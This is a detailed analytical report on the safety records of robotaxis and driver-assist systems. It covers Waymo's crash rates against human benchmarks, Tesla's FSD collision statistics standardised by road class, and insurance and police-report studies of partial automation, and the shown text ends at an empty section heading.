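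Part of the reason is that IIHS took its human drivers from the whole San Francisco urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove almost entirely inside the city. Chen and colleagues put human drivers' police-reported crash rate in the city at 5.86 per million miles, or 8.08 after reweighting towards the districts Waymo served. The rate of 1.56 that IIHS calculated for Waymo would be 73% or 81% lower than those benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They chose urbanised areas because the government publishes mileage for them, and splitting the figures by county would have required assumptions they preferred not to make.

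Missing police records account for more of the difference between cities. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix and 43% in Los Angeles. Police in the Bay Area probably seldom record crashes without injuries, since drivers there are unlikely to be that much more prone to hurting someone when they crash. The missing records make human drivers look better than they are. When IIHS counted only injury crashes, the reduction in San Francisco was 76%, close to the other cities.

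The government's mileage estimate for the area also jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which lowered the human rate from 2.72 to 2.03 in the year when Waymo did most of its driving. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

The rest of the gap between 76% and 90% comes from Waymo's method, which corrects for unreported injuries and reweights by map cell. Both adjustments raise the human rate, so Waymo's 90% is better read as the upper end of a plausible range. For San Francisco, the city is the right comparison, so the IIHS figure of 35% is almost certainly too low.

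Waymo's human benchmarks for its older cities come from 2022, but it drove more than four-fifths of its miles in 2025 and 2026. In the IIHS data, the human injury-crash rate rose by about a third in Phoenix and fell by about a fifth in the San Francisco area between 2022 and 2024. A benchmark one-fifth lower would change Waymo's estimated crash reduction in San Francisco from 90% to about 87%.

### Insurance claims

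Insurance records are independent of police and federal reports. Liability insurance pays other people for harm that the insured driver caused, so liability claims mostly come from crashes in which somebody blamed the insured car, whereas Waymo's safety hub counts crashes regardless of blame.

Di Lillo and colleagues at Swiss Re and Waymo first compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. Their *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024) extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims, nine where human drivers would have had roughly 75, and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Musselwhite's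 *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles* (2024).

The researchers added a second benchmark of only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better brakes, sensors and automatic emergency braking than the average car. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this benchmark. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole population, though some of that difference may reflect who buys new cars. The age of human-driven cars explains only a little of Waymo's advantage.

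The claims result is better than the IIHS result of 68% partly because it leaves out crashes for which the other driver pays. When a human driver rear-ends a waiting robotaxi, IIHS counts a Waymo crash, but normally no liability claim follows against Waymo. The number of claims also depends on people's willingness to file them, and nobody knows whether people are more willing to file against a large company than against a private motorist.

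*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurance trade association NAMIC wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, why, and what repairs cost before its members price automated miles differently. Evidence of fewer claims would not be enough, because an insurer can lose money on a car that seldom crashes if each repair involves replacing a lidar unit.

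### Which crashes remain

Waymo's hub divides crashes by type. For each type, the next table gives the number of crashes that Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles and the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crash type | Injury crashes, human / Waymo | Airbag crashes, human / Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 / 15 | 241 / 12 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 / 88 | 57 / 34 |
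| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 / 12 | 23 / 3 |
| Single vehicle | 72 / 2 | 54 / 0 |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 / 23 | 30 / 19 |

Intersection crashes make up 46% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Human drivers cause these crashes by running red lights, misjudging gaps and failing to look, so software that monitors every direction at once has an advantage. The cars have also nearly eliminated single-vehicle crashes.

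Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than half, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub's data don't show which car hit the other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more.

Jang studied the same question without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types in a group of cars that crashed with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The method therefore covers every operator. It cannot show how often anyone crashes, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix.

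Among rear-end crashes serious enough to count, Jang found that robotaxis hit the car ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit them from behind. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal because every rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind.

Combining Jang's ratio with Waymo's counts gives a rough estimate of how often people run into the back of a robotaxi. Waymo's cars would have been hit from behind in about 78 of their 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, and human drivers in about half of their 169, or 85. For airbag crashes, the estimates are about 30 for Waymo and 29 for human drivers. On these figures, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. The estimate could be off by a fair amount because it borrows a ratio from a different set of crashes, but like the wide interval from IIHS, it gives no firm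 evidence of a reduction.

A car that brakes sharply or hesitates where people expect it to go may contribute to rear-end crashes, even when the driver behind is legally at fault. Jang looked for signs of this and found that robotaxis hit from behind were already stationary in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is only mildly reassuring, because it doesn't show how abruptly the cars had stopped.

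Two other differences held up under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones, between 23% and 46% of the human share. Single-vehicle crashes made up between 19% and 56% of the human share. The single-vehicle result is better supported because Jang could check the language model's coding of those crashes against fields in the federal form, and the errors were biased against the finding. The form has no field that identifies turns across a path, so the coding of those crashes remains partly unchecked.

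There is less evidence on crashes with people outside cars. Waymo (2025) reports that over the 56.7 million miles covered by the peer-reviewed paper, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The IIHS data contain one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. The cyclist crash rate is 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. These counts are too small to confirm or contradict Waymo's figures.

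### Objections and replies

Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo, which had no occupants to injure. Six of those 31 crashes led to a possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo carried someone. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as those with occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would then have been about 66% instead of 75%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers.

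Differences in who is aboard explain part of Waymo's reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Airbag crashes support this conclusion because they don't depend on who is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in them is as large as its reduction in injuries.

Whether to treat the empty seat as a bias or a benefit depends on the question. Teoh and colleagues call it a statistical bias but accept that exposing fewer people to injury may be a real gain for the public. But a robotaxi also has to drive empty to fetch its next passenger, and those miles put everyone else on the street at risk. If every passenger mile requires about one empty mile, roughly the proportion Hubbard found in California, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.3 per million passenger miles, still a third of the human benchmark.

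At their current crash rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before they caused more crashes than they prevented. Waymo understates its own case when it argues that this would happen only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%.

The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. That is fair, but it limits the conclusion to city streets, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have made a similar point about the cars driving only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it will report freeway results separately once it has enough miles, but its suspension of freeway rides in November 2026 delays that.

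Mild weather explains very little of Waymo's lower crash rate. Wet roads were involved in 4.9% of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data and in two of Waymo's 64. Removing all the wet-road crashes from the human record, while keeping the miles people drove in the rain, would only change the reduction from 68% to 67%. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. That probably reflects how much Waymo's cars drive at night, but no one has published the mileage needed to check.

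A more serious concern is that Waymo's employees write the hub and the peer-reviewed papers, and co-wrote the insurance study. IIHS is independent of Waymo, and its researchers judged each crash themselves, but they relied on operators' narratives and calculated crash rates using mileage that Waymo supplied.

The narratives seem to matter. When Jang's language model read them to decide which car had hit the other, it identified only 7 of the 26 cases in which the form's data on points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other car. Jang therefore used the form's data.

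Misreporting is unlikely to be large enough to overturn the result. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes would match the human rate only if the company were hiding two-thirds of such crashes or overstating its mileage threefold. Crashes serious enough to count usually involve another driver, a police officer or an insurer, and NHTSA can punish a company that fails to report them. It reached a consent order with Cruise after that company failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders can also check Waymo's list of crashes against the federal files, but they have no comparable way to audit its mileage city by city.

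Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, whose mileage nobody knows. The insurance study accounts for old cars but not for bad drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider a comparison with careful drivers equally legitimate and warn that crashing less than people do doesn't make a robotaxi safe. Their result suggests that a driver would have to crash a third as often as the average person to match Waymo on police-reportable crashes, which plenty of careful people may do. Matching it on serious injuries would require about one-twentieth of the average rate, a far harder standard.

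Remote workers sometimes advise the software, so some people credit humans with part of the safety record. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous. The federal data can't show how much the help matters, because the reporting form doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two.

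### Operators that publish no mileage

For other companies, crash reports are public, but there is almost no public mileage data for calculating crash rates. Cruise left the most evidence. IIHS judged 50 of its crashes reportable or possibly reportable, and 41 of them happened with no human driver aboard, mostly in San Francisco in 2023. These were 35% of the crashes that Cruise reported, compared with 18% for Waymo. Side impacts at right angles made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's.

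The figures suggest that Cruise's cars had worse crashes, but the two companies drove in different places at different times, and Cruise may simply have reported fewer minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison that did have mileage from California's regulators, found a higher rate of contacts per million miles for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, when each company had driven at most a million driverless miles there. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023.

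Zoox had ten reportable or possibly reportable crashes through the end of 2024, none recorded as driverless. Its public service began later, so the IIHS data don't show how that service performs.

Jang's method is the only one that allows a comparison including these companies. With Waymo removed, the remaining robotaxis still ran into the car ahead about 14 times for every 100 times that another car ran into them, though the interval runs from 0 to 45. Most of those crashes were probably Cruise's. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. Until it does, they cannot calculate a crash rate for any operator that keeps its mileage private.

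## Tesla's own records of supervised driving

Tesla's cars automatically report crashes and miles, whether FSD (Supervised) is on or the owner is driving by hand. The company's public safety page compares FSD with the average American vehicle and suggests that FSD cuts major collisions by almost nine-tenths. The *Article 39* dossier, which Tesla published for European regulators, splits collisions and miles by type of road, in enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation. On the dossier's counts, the reduction in major collisions is about 50% when FSD is compared with newer Teslas driven by hand on the same kinds of road.

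### The headline claim

When Tesla launched its safety page in November 2025, it reported about 5.1 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, against a US average of 699,000, according to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. By spring 2026 the figures were 5.3 million and 660,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). These equal 0.19 and 1.52 major collisions per million miles, so the rate with FSD on was 88% lower. Miles driven with FSD on had by then passed 10 billion, well above the 6.5 billion in the European dossier. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's plan to update the page every quarter with totals for the latest twelve months. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, reports that Tesla claimed in November 2026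 that FSD had nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, said in July 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting that November.

Tesla calculates the US average as the miles all vehicles drove divided by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. For its own fleet, it counts a collision as major only if an airbag or another one-time restraint deploys in the Tesla itself.

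These definitions differ in ways that favour Tesla. Many cars are towed after a crash even though their airbags did not fire. When one car in a two-car crash needs towing, the US average counts both vehicles. Tesla's count of major collisions leaves out crashes in which a Tesla damages another car badly enough that the other car needs a tow, but the Tesla's own restraints do not deploy. A smaller difference works against Tesla. The federal mileage includes heavy trucks, but the crash sample leaves out crashes that involve only trucks.

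Reuters examined the comparison in May 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* describes in detail. The federal data have a separate category for crashes in which airbags fired, so Tesla could have compared crashes of the same kind. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan made that comparison for Reuters, the advantage fell from ten times to about three. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing.

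Even the factor of three compares new cars with old ones. According to the same investigation, Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles as a whole are 12.8. Newer cars of every make have equipment that prevents crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on automated vehicle safety, made this objection soon after the launch. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), he argues that the fair comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas with FSD off. For highways, Tesla then reported 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD and about 5 million without it, a factor of 1.8.

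Tesla agrees that comparing cars within its own fleet is the most direct method, and says the comparison with the US average only reinforces the result. In July 2026 Tesla reported 5.5 million miles between major collisions with FSD and 2.2 million for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, or 60% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD. The multiples Tesla advertises come from the comparison with the US average, which it considers less direct.

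### The same kinds of road

The European dossier has counts for January to October of 2024 and 2025. Tesla froze the data in October 2025 and spent several months auditing them with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The audit checked which mode each car was in, removed duplicate collisions and compared the events with telemetry.

Tesla's definitions of major and minor collisions come from a federal regulation. A collision is major if an airbag or other single-use restraint deploys. It is minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision under FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Without such a rule, a crash would count as manual driving if the driver took over a second before impact.

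In ten months of 2025, North American Teslas with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles with FSD on, or 0.20 per million miles. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring, had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.51 per million. The crude rate with FSD was 61% lower.

Owners drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their hand-driven miles. Hand-driven Teslas crash about a fifth as often on highways as on residential streets. Standardisation corrects for this by estimating how many collisions hand-driven Teslas would have had if they had driven the same number of miles as FSD on each class of road. The dossier has four road classes: highways, arterials (main through roads), urban collectors (busier streets within towns) and local access roads.

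| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | Hand-driven collisions per million miles | Expected collisions | Actual with FSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 0.213 | 257 | 142 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 201 | 0.459 | 92 | 29 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 423 | 0.760 | 321 | 162 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 82 | 0.999 | 82 | 49 | 40% fewer |
| All roads | 1,912 | | 752 | 382 | 49% fewer |

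Hand-driven Teslas would have had about 752 major collisions, so the rate with FSD is 49% lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 44% and 54%. Repeating the calculation quarter by quarter, in case one group drove more of its miles in winter, gives 753 expected collisions. For minor collisions the crude reduction is also 61%, and standardisation lowers it to 53%.

The same calculation for 2024 gives 158 expected collisions and 106 actual ones, a reduction of 33%. The change from 33% to 49% is larger than chance would explain, and it supports Tesla's view that the system is improving. All of the improvement came on streets. On urban collectors the collision rate with FSD fell by 43%, while on highways it rose by 17%, which could be chance. Owners also began using the system more on streets after a major software release at the end of 2024, and the four road classes are too broad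 to show whether the added streets were easier than the earlier ones.

Motorhead notes that streets made up 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report, and finds that the miles between collisions fell. If the collision rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, the change in roads alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%. A worse average is therefore weak evidence of worse software unless someone repeats the standardisation by road type.

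### What the 49% still mixes together

Road class is the only driving condition Tesla can adjust for across the fleet. If drivers prefer to take over in heavy traffic or bad weather, FSD's collision rate would therefore be lower even if the software did not make driving safer. Tesla writes in the dossier that road class is a meaningful proxy for difficulty, but that it cannot fully exclude other differences. On its safety page, however, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

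The two columns also cover different cars. The FSD column contains only cars with Hardware 4, but the hand-driven column appears to contain every Tesla with active safety features, including much older ones. If newer Teslas crash less often even when people drive them, some of the 49% difference is due to the newer cars rather than FSD.

Tesla removed that difference in a separate study of lane changes in October and November 2025 by including only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, cars using FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes and cars driven by hand had 528 in 106 million, so the rate with FSD was 99% lower. Off highways, it was 95% lower, with 34 collisions in 214 million lane changes against 1,158 in 394 million.

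These reductions are much larger than the 52% for all minor highway collisions. The software may be unusually good at changing lanes, since it can watch the blind spot and the car ahead at once. But drivers choose which lane changes to leave to it, and those they make by hand may include more of the difficult ones. Matching the owners and the cars does not correct for this.

### Older Teslas as a stand-in for the average car

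Tesla also compares FSD with its own oldest cars, mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles without active safety features. It says they resemble the average vehicle on the road, which is more than 12 years old. These cars had 189 major collisions in 160.6 million miles, or 1.18 per million. FSD's rate is 71% to 90% lower, depending on the type of road.

The apparent benefit of FSD depends on the baseline used for comparison. Each row of the following table gives the number of major collisions that one baseline implies for FSD's 1,912 million miles. The actual number was 382.

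| Baseline | Expected collisions | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| US average, at one per 660,000 miles | 2,897 | 87% |
| Older Teslas, same mix of roads | 1,851 | 79% |
| Teslas with active safety features, all roads together | 969 | 61% |
| Teslas with active safety features, same mix of roads | 752 | 49% |

Among Teslas driven by hand, moving from older to newer cars removes 1,099 of the 1,851 expected collisions. Switching FSD on in the newer cars is associated with 370 fewer. Three-quarters of the difference between an old Tesla and a new one running FSD is therefore a difference between older and newer cars driven by hand, which an owner who already has a new Tesla cannot gain by subscribing to FSD.

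The older Teslas may also be a poor stand-in for the average American vehicle. Benedetti's correction implies that the average vehicle goes roughly two million miles between crashes that set off its airbags, about three times the 660,000 miles Tesla gives for it. Newer hand-driven Teslas also go about two million miles, but older ones go only 850,000. If the correction is right, the older Teslas have such crashes at more than twice the average vehicle's rate, despite being of similar age.

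Koopman found another inconsistency in the November 2025 figures, between two baselines that Tesla treats as nearly equivalent. Off highways, the older Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla's figure for the US average was 505,000. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow.

### Crashes that may be missing

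In a letter released in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Their objections covered the towed cars, the age of the fleet, the five-second rule and gaps in the telemetry.

Tesla counts a crash as supervised driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's rule for federal crash reports reaches back 30 seconds. At 65 mph a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and about half a mile in 30. Tesla says its rule allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. The rule also covers crashes in which the system shuts itself off just before impact. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can take much longer than five seconds to understand a situation and respond, so a crash that began with the software's mistake may be counted as manual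 driving.

A longer window would add collisions, but it would have to add about 370 to the 382 already counted to erase the difference from hand-driven Teslas. That seems unlikely, since many crashes 20 seconds after a takeover would have little to do with the software. The five-second rule could still leave out a meaningful share of the system's errors. Tesla has the data to publish the count under both windows, which would show how much the choice matters.

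Tesla's telemetry may miss a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment, and Tesla acknowledges in its report that connectivity and damage affect what it captures. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. These missing crashes make Tesla's cars look better against the US average, which comes from police reports. They matter less for comparisons within Tesla's fleet, because a hand-driven Tesla can lose its connection in the same way.

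Missing crashes matter most for deaths, which are so rare that leaving out even a few can distort the rate. Tesla doesn't publish a fatality rate on its safety page because, it says, the cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone died. Koopman points out that the company must report deaths to NHTSA and could also use its own insurance records.

Outsiders would normally check such a count against the federal crash reports. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reports on driver-assist systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes. That share alone does not show that Tesla's system is worse, since Tesla owners probably drive more assisted miles than anyone else. But Tesla redacts the narrative on 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the road was inside the operating domain,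 calling these details confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

Researchers can still count the crashes when the narratives are redacted, but they cannot judge what happened in each one the way Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's narratives. Lambert tries to work around this by matching the city, month, vehicle and time in the reports with local news of fatal crashes. This method can identify individual cases but cannot produce a rate.

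The fields that remain visible allow one rough check. Motorhead counts 950 federal reports of Tesla driver-assist crashes with airbags deployed in January to September 2026, and the growth rates he gives imply about 350 for the same months of 2025. Tesla's European dossier has 322 major collisions for those months of 2025. It is unclear why the two 2025 figures are so close. The federal one should be much higher, because it also includes older hardware and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assist system, and uses the 30-second window.

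The dossier and the federal reports may differ for innocent reasons, since the dossier covers all of North America while the federal reports cover only the United States, and airbag or road fields may be blank in some reports. But Tesla may also have failed to report some crashes that its telemetry recorded. According to Koopman, NHTSA was already investigating how Tesla reports severe crashes. Without the narratives, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can match the crashes in the two lists.

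Tesla's past conduct affects how much people trust its data. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, says in *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* that on the surface FSD seems to perform "fairly well", but he puts "very little faith" in the numbers because of what he calls Tesla's past deceptions. Koopman cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash, in which Tesla said it did not have a crash record that the car had sent.

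RDW's audit partly answers these doubts, since the regulator examined how Tesla assigned collisions to FSD or to the driver, but it could not add crashes that never reached the database. Koopman concluded in November 2025 that the safety page supported no useful conclusion about FSD's safety. That was reasonable for the page as it stood, but the dossier's counts by road class narrow the possible explanations for the 49% difference. The remaining differences in cars, drivers and conditions could explain all of it only if they made hand-driven miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road.

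The senators also want NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, and the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA says its crash reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency therefore lacks the exposure data it would need to check Tesla's claim.

### Evidence from European roads

Tesla also showed the disputed statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). After the Dutch approved the system, a Tesla policy manager emailed the Swedish authorities that the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures use US data and assume that a Tesla running FSD replaces every vehicle, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans,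 Senators Want Proof* (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would examine the basis for the headline figures. Reuters later reported that Tesla had pressed European regulators to keep FSD safety data secret.

The dossier itself shows a smaller advantage for FSD when the comparison is with hand-driven Teslas in Europe. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the road class. North American Teslas using FSD match the European hand-driven rate on highways and have a rate about 12% lower over FSD's whole mix of roads. Because the FSD miles were driven in North America, the comparison cannot show how FSD would perform in Europe.

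Tesla's trained staff drove about one million miles with FSD in Europe without a major or minor collision. Over the same distance and mix of roads, European Tesla owners driving by hand would have had about one such collision on average, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. The record is therefore compatible with FSD being either safer or less safe than those owners.

Automatic emergency braking provides more events to count than collisions do. On European highways, arterials and urban collectors, it activated 70% to 97% less often per mile with FSD than in manually driven cars. On local access roads it activated slightly more often, with 37 activations in about 54,000 miles. Tesla notes that the sample is small and mixes software versions. A reduction in activations also does not imply an equal reduction in crashes. On North American highways, activations were 73% less frequent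 with FSD, but major collisions were only 45% less frequent.

Tesla also repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen to test its system. It chose roads with many roundabouts, trams and cyclists, and says it had not trained the system on these routes. Each encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or stop sign counted as a separate test, which the car failed if the safety driver stepped in to keep it safe or legal. The car passed more than 99% of over 230,000 tests. The pass rate was lowest for bus-lane rules and stop signs, at about 93%.

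Judging by the routes' lengths and the number of runs, the car drove about 14,000 miles. It failed 2,267 tests, or about one every six miles. Takeovers may have been rarer than that, because one takeover could fail several tests at once, but Tesla also left out takeovers that happened between tests. The company classes none of the failures as safety-critical. Ordinary trips would contain fewer difficult situations per mile, but on these routes the system regularly relied on a trained person ready to step in.

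## Independent studies of partial automation and its supervisors

Tesla knows whether its system was on when a car crashed. Outside researchers usually don't, because police reports and insurance claims seldom record it. Most have therefore compared cars that have partial automation with similar cars that lack it. Partial automation, also called Level 2 driver assistance, combines lane centring, which steers continuously, with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. In these studies, automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, but researchers have measured little further benefit from lane centring.

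### Separating lane centring from automatic braking

Cars with partial automation almost always have automatic emergency braking as well, and usually lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Both can work when partial automation is off. Researchers who compared only cars that have all these systems with cars that have none would credit lane centring with preventing crashes that automatic braking prevented. They therefore need a third group of cars that have only the emergency systems.

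The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance claims. HLDI (2019) reported early signs that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, was preventing crashes. Its 2021 study of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 did not confirm this. Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, according to IIHS (2024). Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT brought no further reduction.

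BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 had 13% fewer such claims with automatic braking, and 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring again made no difference. Even the gain from adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, IIHS, 2024) found that BMW had put a better braking system in the cars that had it. On some models the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds.

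Insurance claims include many parking-lot bumps that lane centring cannot prevent, so Cicchino used police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She took mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. The table gives the rate ratio for cars with partial automation against cars with only the emergency systems, with 95% intervals.

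| Crashes | Freeways and similar roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On freeways, Rogues with ProPILOT crashed about a quarter less often than those without it. But the gap was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use such systems and ProPILOT centres the car only when it is following another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane departure crashes on freeways widened to 43% in the dark.

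The size of the gap is also evidence against ProPILOT as the explanation, because a system can prevent crashes only while it is on. In a trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's system on for 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT as little, even a perfect system would probably not have prevented 26% of their rear-end crashes on freeways.

However, the data could hide part of any real benefit on freeways, because Cicchino knew how far the cars drove but not on which roads. If ProPILOT buyers do a larger share of their driving on freeways than other Rogue owners, they will have more freeway crashes and fewer slow-road crashes per total mile, even if the system does nothing. That would produce the pattern in the table.

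The BMW result is too imprecise to show whether the system raises or lowers the crash rate while it is on. If drivers had it on for a fifth of their freeway miles, halving the crash rate during those miles would lower the overall rate by 10%, and increasing it by half would raise the overall rate by 10%. Both changes fall within the BMW interval.

The studies support the conclusion that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit from these two early systems. IIHS went further and concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats. The possible benefit from freeway use is small in any case, since Cicchino calculates that the relevant kinds of crash on interstate highways made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021.

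Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), who work for the consultancy Exponent, read much the same evidence more favourably in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They point out that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed favoured partial automation, including HLDI's results for Tesla, BMW and Audi. But the BMW gain disappears once the comparison cars also have automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. Their review better supports a weaker claim, that no crash study had shown partial automation making driving more dangerous. Several of the studies were too small to show such an effect. For example, the one comparison of General Motors' Super Cruise switched on and off had eight relevant crashes.

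### Lane systems from nine automakers

The largest comparison is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). PARTS is a joint project of NHTSA and eleven automakers, not including Tesla. Nine of the automakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation, which does the partnership's analysis, matched the records with police reports from 16 states.

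PARTS had no mileage data, so it used the number of times cars were hit from behind as a substitute, a method called quasi-induced exposure. Cars that drive more get hit from behind more often, and a car's own lane systems should have little effect on that. Suppose cars without lane systems run off the road 100 times for every 400 times they are hit from behind. If cars with lane systems run off the road 95 times for every 400, the systems appear to prevent 5% of these crashes.

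A follow-up on injuries, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), gives these reductions in single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, with 95% intervals:

| Lane systems on the car | All such crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) |
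| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |

Lane keeping steers only when the car starts to drift, so lane centring is the difference between the last two rows. Their intervals overlap almost completely. Automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%, and such crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55%.

The PARTS data show which features the factory had installed but not whether the driver had switched them on. Drivers use lane systems less than the other features, which pulls these estimates towards zero. Being hit from behind is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because road departures are relatively more common on fast rural roads. The analysis doesn't show whether adaptive cruise control, the other half of partial automation, prevents rear-end crashes that automatic braking would miss.

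### Tesla's Autopilot figures after adjustment

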